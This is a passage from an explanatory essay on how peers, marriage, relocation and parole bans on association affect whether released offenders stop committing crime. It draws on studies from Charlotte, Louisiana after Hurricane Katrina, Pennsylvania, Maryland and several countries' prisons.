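The test can mislead if people lose their delinquent friends because they have already changed, as may have happened in the Pathways study. Someone who quits marijuana may also persuade his friends to quit. Warr measured changes in friends and in marijuana use over the same three years, so he couldn't tell which came first. If quitting came first, marriage would appear to work through friends even if the friends had no influence.

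Another problem would remain even if a lottery decided who married. Single men who drop their delinquent friends do so without a wife's encouragement, so they are probably unusually determined to stop offending. Married men who keep seeing such friends despite their wives are probably unusually attached to those friends. In both columns of the table, the test would therefore compare married men with single men who were more likely to stop offending anyway. This makes the direct effect of marriage look too small and the role of friends too large.

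### Friends or attachment?

Defenders of Sampson and Laub can also accept Warr's result but dispute what it means. The wife of Leonard, one of the Glueck men, made him choose between her and his friends. If he gave them up to keep her, her informal social control worked by separating him from his friends. This fits Warr's own data, in which married respondents who had more delinquent friends, or who spent more time with their friends, reported less satisfaction and more stress in their marriages.

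The two explanations still differ in some of their predictions. If attachment restrains people directly, a happy marriage should help someone desist even if their friends stay the same. If the influence comes from peers instead, losing delinquent friends should help even those who have formed no new bond.

Maume and colleagues tested the first prediction with 552 unmarried marijuana users from the same survey, 28 per cent of whom had quit by 1983. About 70 had married, and two-thirds of these reported high satisfaction, support and warmth in their marriages, and little stress. This group's odds of quitting were 2.7 times those of people who stayed single. Less happy marriages made no detectable difference.

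The 2.7 figure barely changed when Maume and colleagues adjusted for how many of each person's close friends used marijuana, but in other versions of the analysis, friends' use accounted for up to 23 per cent of the link. Unlike Warr, they also adjusted for how much people smoked at the start, since heavy users are less likely to quit and may also be less likely to marry.

Friends may have mattered more than these figures suggest, because adjusting for friends in a mediation test can raise the odds ratio for marriage even when marriage has no effect on friends. Suppose marriage raises the chance of quitting from 10 to 25 per cent among people whose friends smoke, and from 50 to 75 per cent among people whose friends don't. The odds ratio is 3 in each group. If half of the married people and half of the single people have friends who smoke, the overall chances are 50 per cent for married people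 and 30 per cent for single people, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.3. Adjusting for friends therefore raises the ratio from 2.3 to 3. In the real data, a rise of this kind could have hidden a fall due to marriage's effect on friends.

The happily married group was also small, at about 50 people, and their marriages were at most three years old. The survey didn't cover whether their spouses used marijuana, so some may have quit because they had married someone who disapproved of it. Two years later, 23 per cent of the quitters reported using marijuana three or more times. Maume and colleagues also acknowledge that giving up marijuana is a poor guide to giving up burglary. Their results make it hard to argue that friends explain the whole marriage effect, but don't show how much of it friends do explain.

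### When old associates are in custody

The second prediction is easier to test, because courts regularly incarcerate offenders' friends, which removes old ties without adding new ones. *Hanging Out with the Usual Suspects* (Billings and Schnepel 2022) uses these removals to study people returning to Charlotte from jail or prison. The 2017 draft covers 14,696 releases between 2000 and 2009.

For each person released from prison, the researchers counted the similar offenders from the same neighbourhood who were in custody at the time of release. "Similar" meant the same race and sex, within a year of the same age, and living within a kilometre before prison. Suppose three such men are in custody when Frank gets out. Two stay there for the whole next year and the third leaves after six months, so Frank has 2.5 peers in custody during his first year. Men who go to prison after his release don't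 count, because Frank might have influenced their crimes.

People who return to neighbourhoods where more residents go to prison may be more likely to reoffend regardless of which neighbours are in custody. Billings and Schnepel therefore compared similar people who went home to the same small area at different times. Whether a neighbour is in custody on a given day depends partly on luck, such as which judge he got and whether the police solved his crime.

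Police rearrested almost half of the released prisoners within a year. Each additional similar peer in custody reduced the chance of rearrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. When that peer was a former partner in crime, the reduction was 12 percentage points, or about a quarter.

A police crackdown could bias the estimates by changing both the number of peers in custody and the chance of rearrest. But the estimates hardly changed when Billings and Schnepel adjusted for local crime rates and the share of crimes that police solved. They also repeated the analysis with false release dates a year too early or too late, and with randomly chosen addresses. Neither showed an effect. This is reassuring because a general change in the neighbourhood should also have produced an effect around the false dates.

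Billings and Schnepel didn't know where most people lived after release, so they used their addresses from before prison. Half of those rearrested within a year gave the same address as before. The others may have lived too far away for their old neighbours to matter, in which case the study understates the influence of peers. But a man whose former criminal partner is in prison may also be more afraid of going back himself, and the study can't separate the effect of this fear from that of losing the partner's company.

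The presence of peers made little difference in the first few months after release and more after about seven months. Billings and Schnepel suggest that it takes time to re-establish relationships. The effect was strongest for people between 25 and 45 and was not statistically significant for those under 25. This is surprising if friends matter mainly to teenagers. It also suggests that old friends can keep people from giving up crime at an age when they otherwise would.

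Released prisoners in Charlotte benefited from their friends' absence even without a new wife or job, as Warr's account would predict. The study shows that company matters in its own right, though it doesn't show that marriage works in the same way. Kirk found more reoffending where parolees were concentrated after Hurricane Katrina, which also suggests that company matters.

A Danish study by Anna Piil Damm and Christian Dustmann helps to separate the influence of people from that of places, because Denmark assigned refugees to municipalities almost at random. Damm and Gorinas (2016) report in *Prison as a Criminal School* that boys were more likely to offend if more of the young people in their area had criminal convictions, especially young people from their own ethnic group. The local crime rate made no difference. These boys were mostly starting to offend rather than trying to stop,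 but the result suggests that contact with offenders matters, not just living in a high-crime area.

### How peers influence each other

An old friend could draw Frank back into crime in several ways. He might teach Frank a skill, such as how to disable an alarm. He might offer an opportunity, because he needs a partner or knows someone who buys stolen goods. He might admire Frank for stealing and mock him for trying to stop. Or the two might be out late with nothing to do, notice an open window and decide to break in.

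Prisons help researchers separate these explanations because they bring offenders together, as Swedish barracks may have done, and prisoners have little say in who arrives during their stay. Suppose two burglars serve time in the same institution, but one arrives when a third of the inmates are burglars and the other when half are. If the second reoffends more, and this holds across many such pairs, exposure to other burglars is probably the cause. Researchers compare people within one institution because courts send more serious offenders to some institutions than to others.

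Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, applied this method to 8,216 young people in 169 juvenile facilities in Florida. Among those who had already committed burglary, 18.5 per cent faced a new burglary charge within a year of release. The figure rose to 21.9 per cent when the share of burglars among their peers was 16 percentage points higher. They found similar effects for petty theft, drug crimes, aggravated assault and serious sex offences, but only among young people who had already committed the same kind of crime.

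When Bayer and colleagues compared young people in different facilities, beginners seemed to pick up new kinds of crime from their peers. This was probably due to selection, because the effect disappeared when they compared young people within the same facility. That doesn't fit the popular idea of prison as a school where burglars train beginners. Bayer and colleagues suggest that experienced offenders get more out of what they learn, since a tip about alarms, for example, is more useful to someone who already breaks into houses.

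However, the same pattern could arise without any teaching if other burglars make a burglar feel that burglary is normal. Damm and Gorinas tried to distinguish the two explanations by studying Danish prisoners aged 18 to 21 who were in prison for the first time. They reasoned that if peers strengthen a criminal identity, the effect should appear for every kind of crime, but if peers pass on knowledge and contacts, it should appear only for crimes that require skill, planning or accomplices.

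Damm and Gorinas found effects for drug crimes, for theft, burglary and fencing, for vandalism and arson, and for threats, but none for violence, sexual offences or weapons offences. The effects were small, at 1 or 2 per cent for a typical difference in peers. They conclude that knowledge and networks explain the results. That explanation fits burglary and drug dealing well, but vandalism and threats require little skill. Damm and Gorinas count these as crimes that are more effective in groups, but also say that oppositional norms often motivate them. A young man can pick up such norms from his friends' approval, so the Danish results don't rule out approval as an influence.

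Opportunity has more direct support. Johnsen and Khoury (2024), in *Peer Effects in Prison*, studied 141,018 prison stays in Norway. They compared pairs of prisoners who overlapped in a prison with pairs who were there a few months apart. Those who overlapped were 38 per cent more likely to later become suspects in the same crime. A prisoner overlapped with 189 others on average, so the chance for any one pair must still be very small, but the difference is hard to explain unless some prisoners met their future accomplices inside.

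In France, Philippe (2024), in *Building Criminal Networks in Prison*, found that fellow prisoners also affected where people later committed crimes, which suggests that they stayed in touch or passed on local knowledge. According to Johnsen and Khoury, Philippe also found that sharing a cell with someone convicted of a drug or property crime increased reoffending of that type, even among people who had never committed it before. Beginners may therefore learn new crimes from a cellmate, even if they don't from inmates they see less often. In Norway, which houses prisoners in single cells, a typical increase in other inmates' criminal experience raised the chance of reoffending within five years by only 1.5 per cent.

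Stevenson (2017), in *Breaking Bad*, found that young people in Florida committed more crime after release if they had served time with aggressive peers from unstable homes. They also developed attitudes more favourable to crime. The effect remained when Stevenson adjusted for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership, and it appeared even where young people were unlikely to meet again. Skills and accomplices therefore can't explain the whole effect, and the young people must have brought something else home, such as a habit of responding to insults with violence. Johnsen and Khoury report, however, that the peers' criminal experience and gang connections did matter among those released close to one another, so distance apparently limits the usefulness of contacts but not the influence of attitudes.

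Prison studies are less informative about idle time, because the inmates' routine is so different from an evening on the street. In the National Youth Survey, changes in how many hours people spent with friends did not predict whether they quit marijuana, but changes in how many of their friends used it were a strong predictor. That counts against idle time as an explanation, at least for marijuana. But the two interviews asked about hours in different ways, which makes an effect harder to detect, and a count of hours doesn't separate evenings on the street from meals at someone's house. Billings and Schnepel think idle time may help explain why construction jobs seem to reduce reoffending more than jobs in shops or restaurants. Builders start early and do exhausting work, so they have less time and energy to see old friends.

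Peers can also influence each other to stay out of trouble. In 2006 Italy released many prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. The time left varied, so some had much more to lose than others. Francesco Drago and Roberto Galbiati found that former prisoners reoffended less when the people they had been imprisoned with had more of their old sentences left. Damm and Gorinas report that this effect was as large as the effect of a former prisoner's own remaining sentence. An offender may therefore not need to leave his old friends if they also have good reasons to stop.

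## Moving away from the old neighbourhood

People leaving prison usually settle close to where they lived before. In Michigan, about a third lived within half a mile of their old address and 60 per cent within five miles, according to research cited in *Rental Assistance and a Fresh Start to Spur Criminal Desistance* (Kirk, 2023). Some of the Glueck men said that leaving the old neighbourhood had helped them stop offending. The best-known evidence for this comes from Louisiana, where Hurricane Katrina kept many released prisoners from going home. Those who moved because of the storm seem to have gone back to prison less often, and the difference lasted for years. Researchers have since run two randomised trials of relocation. One was too small to show much, and the other found less reoffending, at least in the short term.

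### Two groups of prisoners from New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina struck southern Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and the flood destroyed much of the housing in New Orleans. The damage was worst in poor, mostly minority neighbourhoods, where released prisoners usually lived. The sociologist David Kirk told The Marshall Project for *You Can't Go Home Again* that he had visited his in-laws in the city later that year and wondered where released prisoners were going instead.

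People who choose to move may already have decided to stop offending, so Kirk compared a cohort of prisoners from the New Orleans area released between September 2001 and February 2002 with a second cohort released between September 2005 and February 2006, just after Hurricane Katrina. In a 2011 talk, *Going Home (or Not)*, Kirk said that about a quarter of the first cohort settled outside their old parish (Louisiana's name for a county), compared with about half of the second. The share who went to central New Orleans fell from roughly half to 20 per cent, while the share who went to Baton Rouge rose from 2 to 11 per cent.

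Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in the first cohort go back to prison within a year, and 370 of every 1,000 in the second. (These two figures are invented, but the shares who moved are real.) The storm made an extra 250 people per 1,000 move. If nothing else changed, those 250 account for the 30 fewer returns to prison, so moving reduced their risk by 12 percentage points:

effect of moving = difference in reincarceration rate ÷ difference in the share who moved

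(37% − 40%) ÷ (50% − 25%) = −0.12

Galiani and colleagues used the same division to study Argentina's draft lottery. Statisticians call the outside event, which in Kirk's study is the storm, an instrumental variable. Kirk's models rely on the same idea but also adjust for the prisoners' characteristics and for local conditions.

At Kirk's talk, a questioner from the Bureau of Justice Statistics objected that people still had a choice after the storm, so those who moved may have differed from those who went home. Kirk replied that they had little choice because they were competing for housing with everyone else who had lost a home, but he admitted that he had not ruled out selection entirely. The formula avoids much of this problem because it compares whole cohorts, wherever their members ended up living. It is more vulnerable to differences between 2001 and 2005.

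### What else the storm changed

As in Argentina, the division is valid only if the storm affected returns to prison solely by making people move. This is harder to assume for Katrina, which changed almost everything in New Orleans, than for a draft lottery, which changes little except who serves. Even small side effects matter, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies every error by four. If disorder in the courts kept 10 of the 1,000 people in the example out of prison, moving would explain only 20 of the 30 fewer returns, and its true effect would be 8 percentage points instead of 12.

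Several side effects could make moving look more effective than it is. Police in a damaged, half-empty city may have made fewer arrests, and the courts may have taken longer to send people back to prison. Rebuilding presumably created work for labourers, and Schnepel found that job openings in construction reduce reoffending.

Parole supervision could bias the estimate the other way. The parole office in New Orleans kept the same number of staff after many parolees left, so officers had more time to catch the remaining ones breaking the rules. That would have sent more of the second cohort back to prison and hidden part of the benefit of moving. Closer supervision might also lower reoffending even as it raises reincarceration. *From Custody to Community* (2026) used a natural experiment in England and Wales and found that supervision cut reoffending in the first four weeks after release by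 15 per cent, partly because prolific offenders went back to prison for breaking the terms of their supervision.

Kirk adjusted for the average number of contacts parole officers made, and for local wages, unemployment and rents. It is harder to adjust for what the storm did to a prisoner's friends. A man who went back to his old street in late 2005 may have found that the people he used to steal with had left for Baton Rouge. If their absence kept him out of prison, the formula counts this as a benefit of moving, even though he went home.

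The result also depends on the two cohorts being alike in other ways, though they left prison four years apart, and on the storm not keeping anyone at home who would otherwise have moved. The storm could have kept someone at home if, for example, evacuees had already taken the flat in Baton Rouge that a prisoner hoped to rent. Even if all these assumptions hold, the result may not apply to people who would have left New Orleans anyway.

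### Delay or desistance

A university press release, *Moving away lowers re-incarceration risk for parolees* (2009), reported that people who moved were 15 per cent less likely to return to prison within a year. Taken literally, that is a modest effect, since if 40 per cent of those who went home returned to prison, 34 per cent of the movers would too. But Kirk, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*, put the Katrina effect at 15 percentage points, which would mean 25 per cent of the movers. The press release probably left out the word "points". In his 2011 talk, Kirk gave a one-year gap of about 10 points, with almost 40 per cent of those who went home back in custody. This broad measure included local jails, federal prisons and prisons in other states. Even that gap is a reduction of about a quarter.

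A one-year gap might only be a delay. Someone who arrives in a strange town doesn't know where to sell stolen goods, has no partners in crime and is unfamiliar to the local police. All three could change within a few months. To see whether the effect faded, Kirk followed the two cohorts for three years and examined the hazard of reincarceration, which is the risk of going back in a given period among people who have not yet done so. He set out three possibilities:

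1. In a short pause, the movers' hazard starts lower and then rises to meet the hazard of those who went home.
2. In a catch-up, the movers' hazard rises above the others', because the people most likely to reoffend are still free and now do so.
3. In a real change of behaviour, the movers' hazard stays lower throughout.

The results suggest that moving did more than delay reoffending. *Residential Change as a Turning Point in the Course of Crime* (Kirk, 2012) found that at no point in the three years did movers have a higher risk of returning to prison than people who went back to their old parish. Kirk estimated that by the end of that period, 69 per cent of those who returned to their old parish had gone back to prison, against 54 per cent of those who moved. His 2023 article puts the difference at 13 percentage points over eight years. If moving had only postponed reoffending by a year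 or two, the gap should have largely closed by then.

The movers did better even though they went to places with slightly higher unemployment and slightly lower wages and household incomes. Kirk thinks they benefited from being separated from their criminal friends and having a chance to form new routines. This fits the results from Charlotte, where released prisoners did better if more of their old associates were in custody. But the Louisiana prison records don't show whom anyone spent time with. Nancy La Vigne, then a researcher at the Urban Institute in Washington, suggested to Kirk that some people may have moved to join relatives who had fled the city. If so, the movers may have had more family support than the people who went home, and part of the effect would come from that support rather than from separation from old friends.

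### Too many parolees in one place

Katrina also spread released prisoners more thinly across the state. Kirk's 2015 article, *A natural experiment of the consequences of concentrating former prisoners*, uses this change to study whether living near more former prisoners affects a person's chance of returning to prison. The Marshall Project reports that 34 per cent of parolees went back to prison within a year in neighbourhoods where five in every 1,000 residents had recently left prison. In similarly poor neighbourhoods with one per 1,000, the figure was 22 per cent. Each additional parolee per 1,000 residents raised the chance of reincarceration by about 11 per cent, according to Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods*. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20 per cent would rise to 22.2 per cent.

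Kirk suspects that distrust of the police grows where many recently released prisoners live close together. Parole officers might also watch such neighbourhoods more closely. The figures include people who returned to prison for breaking parole rules as well as for new crimes, so closer supervision could explain part of the difference.

If concentration does increase reoffending, dispersing parolees should reduce the total, but it also moves some of it to other places. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 residents each, and 60 parolees are to live in them. Using Kirk's figures, and a rate of about 27 per cent for three parolees per 1,000 residents, the expected number back in prison within a year is:

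| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parolees in A, 10 in B | 17.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 30 parolees in each | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

Dispersal prevents about three returns to prison, but neighbourhood B now has nearly four times as many as before. Its residents could reasonably object, even though the two neighbourhoods together are better off. Kirk expects some such displacement along with a net reduction.

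Reincarceration also doesn't fully measure the effects on neighbourhoods, because it leaves out crimes by other residents whom the newcomers might influence. *Parolee concentration, parolee embeddedness, and the reciprocal relationship with crime rates*, a study of five large Texas cities, found that a higher concentration of parolees increased violent crime. If each additional parolee adds the same amount of crime wherever he lives, dispersing parolees only moves the crime elsewhere. Dispersal reduces total crime if each parolee does more harm where more parolees already live, as Kirk's results imply. When asked about effects on the receiving neighbourhoods, Kirk said he doubted that a few parolees in each town would make much difference, but that he needed to investigate further.

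### How far is far enough?

Moving doesn't always reduce crime. Moving to Opportunity, a large federal experiment that began in the 1990s, gave poor families vouchers to rent homes in better-off neighbourhoods. In the long run, it made no statistically significant difference to arrests or imprisonment. Kirk thinks this is because most families moved only a short way, so they could easily keep their old friends. Patrick Sharkey and Robert Sampson similarly found that Chicago teenagers became more violent if they moved within the city and less violent if they left it.

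Distance is a reasonable explanation, but Moving to Opportunity also differed from Katrina in who moved. Its participants were families rather than people just out of prison, and many of the children had no criminal friends to leave behind.

*The Effects of Residential Mobility on Criminal Persistence and Desistance* tested distance more directly by comparing the same people over time as they entered adulthood. After moving to another county, they reported less offending and were arrested less often. Both changes appeared immediately and lasted. Longer moves were more likely to reduce self-reported offending, whereas moves of any distance reduced arrests, possibly because even a short move takes a person away from police officers who recognise him. Studies that count only arrests or returns to prison, as Kirk's do, may therefore exaggerate how much people change when they move.

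This comparison cannot rule out dynamic selection, since a person may move to another county because he has found a job there or wants to get away from drugs.

### Assigning people to a new place

To avoid the problems of both voluntary moves and hurricanes, Kirk designed a randomised trial, the Maryland Opportunities through Vouchers Experiment (MOVE). It offered men leaving prison six months of free housing about 40 miles from home. Men from Baltimore could take the housing only in Prince George's County, next to Washington, and men from Prince George's County only in Baltimore, so that neither place would end up with more parolees than before. Kirk chose this distance because it would keep the men out of their old neighbourhoods most of the time but still let them see their families.

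Kirk and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 men. In 2015 the control group received free housing in their home area. In 2016 they received none, partly because the researchers wanted to recruit only men who would seriously consider moving. Police rearrested the following numbers within a year:

| Year | Offered housing away from home | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 9 (free housing at home) |
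| 2016 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 7 (no free housing) |

Even if the programme did nothing, a difference at least as large as the one in 2016 would turn up about three times in ten. That difference also combines the effect of moving with the effect of a free home. Only the 2015 comparison isolates the effect of moving, and nobody in either of its groups was arrested. Kirk and colleagues say that the pilot suggests some benefit to moving, but its results are equally consistent with no benefit from moving and a large benefit from the free housing.

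In both years, only half of the volunteers offered housing in the new area took it up. Of the two men in the 2016 group whom police rearrested, one had taken the housing and one had not. Low take-up would also make a full trial expensive. If moving reduces reoffending by 15 percentage points but only half of the group moves, the two groups will differ by about 7.5 points, and detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

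*Residential Relocation and Recidivism* (Nakamura, 2018) describes a Pennsylvania trial that tested relocation more cleanly. About half of the state's parolees pass through community corrections centres, which are halfway houses for people recently released from prison. The trial randomly assigned volunteers to a centre in their old neighbourhood or in a different one. Both groups had somewhere to live, so free housing cannot explain a difference between them. Those sent to a new neighbourhood had fewer rearrests and fewer returns to prison after a rearrest, at least in the relatively short term.

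This experiment is the strongest evidence that moving itself helps, because chance decided who moved and no hurricane changed other conditions at the same time. It is weaker evidence of desistance, because the follow-up was too short to distinguish a lasting change from a pause. Relocation also reduced only certain measures of recidivism, so those reductions may be partly due to luck. The Louisiana results last longer but rest on shakier assumptions, so each study partly makes up for the other's main weakness.

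In Pennsylvania, older parolees, drug users and people with fewer social attachments tended to benefit most from moving. The result for drug users makes sense if familiar places set off cravings. Kirk cites addiction research in which drug users reacted physically to surroundings they associated with drugs. Someone new to an area has no such associations with its streets. Nakamura quotes a young man who had moved to another part of Philadelphia: "I don't know the drug dealers and they don't know me".

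### Family and the rules of parole

A person who moves away from bad company may also leave behind the people most willing to help him. La Vigne and her colleagues followed about 1,500 people leaving prison in several states, and were surprised by how much support families gave, even families with criminal histories. Relatives provided housing and money. In Maryland, released prisoners most often found work through friends.

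Kirk replies that families are not always a good influence. Nakamura cites figures from Maryland, where about 40 per cent of released prisoners had a relative in prison and about 70 per cent had one with a drug or alcohol problem. The same relative may do both good and harm, such as a brother who offers a spare room but uses heroin at home. Nakamura also describes an older Dutch study, which found that young people from unstable families benefited more from moving than those from stable ones. This and the Pennsylvania finding on social attachment suggest that relocating everybody would be a mistake.

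Yet most American states require parolees to return to the county where they lived before prison or where they were convicted. Texas, for example, has written this into its Government Code. Such rules make it harder for people to leave, and many want to. Kirk never advertised the small Maryland pilot, but he received more than 100 letters from prisoners asking to join. One wrote that going back to his part of Baltimore would put his probation at risk.

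Relaxing the rules to let parolees live in another county would cost little, and far less than paying their rent there. Kirk estimates that Louisiana saves about $14 million on each group of released prisoners because it now sends about 600 fewer parolees back to prison than before Katrina. Relocation probably accounts for only part of that saving, since other things also changed in Louisiana over those years.

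Abolishing rules that require released prisoners to return to their old area might not achieve much by itself. Louisiana had no such rule before Katrina, and three-quarters of released prisoners from New Orleans went back to their old parish anyway. Some wanted to be near their families, but others had nowhere else to live. In Maryland, Kirk and colleagues found that a lack of income was often a bigger obstacle to getting a lease than a criminal record. They had planned to pay three months' rent for each man, but had to double that because landlords feared they would have to evict him.

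## "Knifing off" the past and its critics

Criminologists often say that marriage, the army or a move helps an offender stop by "knifing off" the past, meaning that it cuts him off from the people, places and opportunities that went with his offending. Many parole systems try something similar by forbidding released prisoners to see one another, though there is almost no direct evidence on whether these bans reduce crime. Critics of the idea think that losing an old life does little good unless something replaces it. Some people also stop offending while keeping close ties to others with criminal records.

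### How the meaning changed

The phrase comes from writing about military training, which takes a recruit away from home and puts him in uniform among strangers. *Joining the Ranks* (McGurk, Cotting and colleagues, 2013) describes basic training as stripping a recruit of his identity and replacing it with another.

Elder, Gimbel and Ivie (1991) found that American veterans were more likely to call military service a turning point if they had entered young, if their families had suffered hardship in the Depression and if they had done well in the military. The men also tended to call an event a turning point when it had turned out well. This is a problem for any theory that relies on such memories, including the memories of the Glueck men. If two men leave the same street for the same camp, perhaps only the one who prospers will later say that leaving changed his life. Interviews therefore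 probably make knifing off seem to work more reliably than it does.

Sampson and Laub widened the meaning of "knifing off". Summing up their 2003 book, *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives*, they wrote that all the turning points the Glueck men had named, from marriage to reform school, knife off the past to varying degrees. An army camp replaces almost everything in a man's life at once, whereas a newly married man may live on the same street and drink with the same brothers. Sampson and Laub list a new identity as a separate mechanism, so by "knifing off" they seem to mean losing old company and routines more than losing an old self.

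Being cut off from ordinary life can also keep people in crime. Sampson and Laub, in *A Life-Course Theory of Cumulative Disadvantage and the Stability of Delinquency*, draw on labelling theory, which holds that a person whom the courts label a criminal may lose access to ordinary routines and opportunities and turn to other offenders for support. Reform school took the Glueck boys away from their friends, and some later named it as their turning point, but it also made them harder to employ. Knowing that reform school knifed off a boy's past is therefore not enough to predict whether he would offend more or less.

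### Amputation or reconstruction

Maruna and Roy (2007), in *Amputation or Reconstruction*, complained that the phrase had become common in criminology although nobody had defined it well. Suppose that Frank, the invented burglar, moves to another city. He might lose at least four things, and each could come back in a different way:

| What Frank loses | Example | How it could come back |
|---|---|---|
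| Opportunities | He doesn't know anyone who buys stolen goods | He meets a new buyer |
| Associates | His old partners live hours away | They phone him |
| A role | Nobody relies on him to pick locks | A new friend finds out that he can |
| His past self | He stops thinking of himself as a burglar | Nobody will hire him, and he decides he hasn't changed |

Maruna and Roy recommend talking about knifing off opportunities rather than "the past", which is vaguer. This seems sensible, because a researcher can check whether Frank still has access to a buyer, whereas his memories, skills and criminal record stay with him when he moves. Maruna and Roy also want to reserve the term for extreme structural and social barriers. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that knifing off lies on a spectrum, since the mild end would presumably include a curfew or a new shift at work.

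It also matters who ends the friendships. If Frank drops his friends himself, he may do so because he has already decided to stop stealing, in which case the break is a result of his change rather than its cause. If a judge or a hurricane separates him from them, his decision can't have caused the separation, but he may not want it and may look for ways around it. Leonard, the Glueck man whose wife made him choose between her and his friends, falls somewhere in between.

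Maruna and Roy ask whether knifing off is necessary or sufficient for desistance. The Louisiana figures suggest it is neither. Kirk estimates that more than half of the released prisoners who moved were back in prison within three years, while nearly a third of those who went home stayed out. Some of those who went home and stayed out may have committed crimes without getting caught, but probably not all of them did.

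Maruna and Roy think knifing off works best when a person also has a clear script for a future without crime, meaning an idea of how to live that is detailed enough to act on. If Frank arrives in the new city with no job, no friends and no plan for Friday night, he has lost his old life but has nothing to do instead, and burglary is still what he knows best. The army gives a recruit a script for nearly every hour of the day, but only until he leaves. That would fit the Swedish finding that conscripts committed fewer crimes of some kinds during service and more crime afterwards, although damaged job prospects could also explain it.

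The article's title contrasts amputation, which removes the diseased part and leaves the rest alone, with reconstruction, which keeps much of the old material and makes something different from it. In *Identity Change and Desistance from Crime*, Maruna favours the psychologist Dan McAdams's definition of identity as an evolving story that "reconstructs the past and anticipates the future". If that is right, people cannot simply cut off their past, because they need it to explain who they are now. A former burglar who counsels young offenders is using his past, and many people who desist tell redemption narratives in which earlier crimes lead to later good works.

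Maruna and Roy's claim about scripts is plausible but hard to test, because once we know whether someone who moved away stopped offending, it is easy to say that he did or didn't have a script. Hunter and Farrall, in *Emotions, Future Selves, and the Process of Desistance*, point out that researchers often say picturing a future self helps offenders, but that it is unclear how this works when a chance to offend comes up. Researchers could ask people about their plans before a relocation trial such as the one Nakamura describes, which randomly assigned Pennsylvania parolees to halfway houses in their old neighbourhood or a different one. If Maruna and Roy are right, people who had clear plans beforehand should benefit most from relocation.

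### Keeping some ties

A clean break does seem to help some people. *Mtoto Wa Nyoka Ni Nyoka*, an interview study of men in Dar es Salaam, describes Rashid, who used to steal and take drugs. After his mother died, he left the informal settlement where they had lived. He saw this as a fresh start, away from friends whose risky activities later got them killed. But he also joined a new household by moving in with a relative, so his story fits Maruna and Roy's account at least as well as simple amputation.

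People who leave gangs often keep some ties to them, partly because the members may include their relatives and many of their neighbours. Homeboy Industries, which the priest Greg Boyle founded in Los Angeles in 1988, relies on such ties. It removes gang tattoos and provides job training and therapy, but its counsellors include former gang members, so people who want to leave gang life spend their days with others who have left it.

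In *Divided We Fall*, Binnall cites a study that began tracking 300 former Homeboy participants in 2008. About a third had gone back to prison, compared with roughly 67 per cent of released prisoners across California. This comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because people who seek out Homeboy may already want to change. Binnall also reports that 90 per cent of those who graduate from Delancey Street, a similar organisation in San Francisco, never return to drugs or crime, but that figure leaves out everyone who dropped out. The figures suggest that many people can stay out of prison without avoiding other former offenders, though they don't show that such company helps people stop offending.

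Weaver objects to theories that sort a person's acquaintances into good and bad influences and assume that he must replace the bad ones with good ones. His relationship with the same person can also change. If a man's old burglary partner has a child and gives up burglary, the partner may talk him out of the next one. The Italian pardon study found something similar, in that former prisoners reoffended less when the people they had served time with had more to lose.

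Families are especially hard to classify. *Non-Association Conditions among Released Women* (McKendy and Ricciardelli, 2022) reviews research by Tara Opsal on women on parole in Colorado. Most of the women said that most or all of the people who supported them had criminal histories. Some ignored the rules against seeing such people, while others obeyed and ended up with no close ties. Andrea Leverentz found that family ties could be central to the identity of Black women leaving prison in the United States, even when those ties caused strain or hindered desistance. A sister who sells drugs may also be the only person willing to look after a woman's children while their mother works.

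### Bans on association

Parole authorities have tried to force parolees to cut these ties since the nineteenth century. Under an English law of 1853, convicts could leave prison early on a licence that forbade them to "habitually associate with notoriously bad characters", such as thieves and prostitutes. American parole boards later adopted similar rules. Binnall, a law professor who was once on parole, reports that 48 of 51 American jurisdictions had such a rule in 1969, 20 in 1996 and 31 in 2008. Wang (2023), in *Guilty by association*, counted 28 that made such a rule a standard condition of parole.

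The bans in Massachusetts and Iowa prohibit contact with anyone who has a criminal record, and about one in three American adults has one. Wang also notes that 59 per cent of prisoners have had an immediate relative in prison or jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a ban that stopped two cousins from seeing each other without permission, partly because their probation officers could approve the contact.

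Binnall found that nobody had tested whether banning parolees from contact with other people who have criminal records works, so the evidence for and against these bans is indirect. The Charlotte study gives them some support, since released prisoners there did better when their old associates were in custody, especially if those associates were former partners in crime. These results make a better case for keeping former accomplices apart than for banning contact with everyone who has a record. Custody also kept the Charlotte associates away, whereas a parole ban works only if people obey it.

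Research on parole conditions in general is less encouraging. In Pennsylvania, the interviewers who choose special conditions are assigned to prisoners almost at random, and some are stricter than others. LaForest used this variation to estimate the effect of extra supervision, and found that it led to more parole violations but had little effect on new arrests or employment. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Post-release Supervision* (2017) cites a meta-analysis in which parole supervision as a whole reduced reoffending by only about 2 per cent. Neither result is specifically about bans on association. There is no particular reason to think these bans are useful when other conditions are useless or harmful, though it is possible.

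Any test would also need to count new crimes separately from returns to prison. Suppose that without a ban, 40 of every 100 parolees return to prison for new crimes. With a ban, 36 return for new crimes and another 10 for meeting someone they were told to avoid. The ban has reduced crime by a tenth, but returns to prison have risen from 40 to 46. Even the fall in crime might not mean that anyone has desisted, because the 10 people imprisoned for breaking the ban have less chance to offend.

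McKendy and Ricciardelli show how bans on associating with people involved in crime can damage the ties that are supposed to help people stop offending. They read the parole files of 43 women in a large Canadian city, 39 of whom were under such orders. One woman's parole officer refused to let her live with her mother and young child because the mother had a criminal record. She had to stay in a halfway house where all the residents had criminal records. Another woman was in a car with a fellow resident who was apparently driving her to work. The police found nothing wrong, but the authorities suspended her release. Her parole officer later rang her employer to check her schedule. The call revealed that she was on parole, and she lost her job.

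The files also include a case of the kind the bans aim to prevent. One woman seemed to be doing well for several months, with a job and regular counselling, until police arrested her on drug charges along with a former prisoner. The sample can't show which kind of case is more common, because all the women came from a centre for parolees who needed extra help and the files contain only what officials chose to record.

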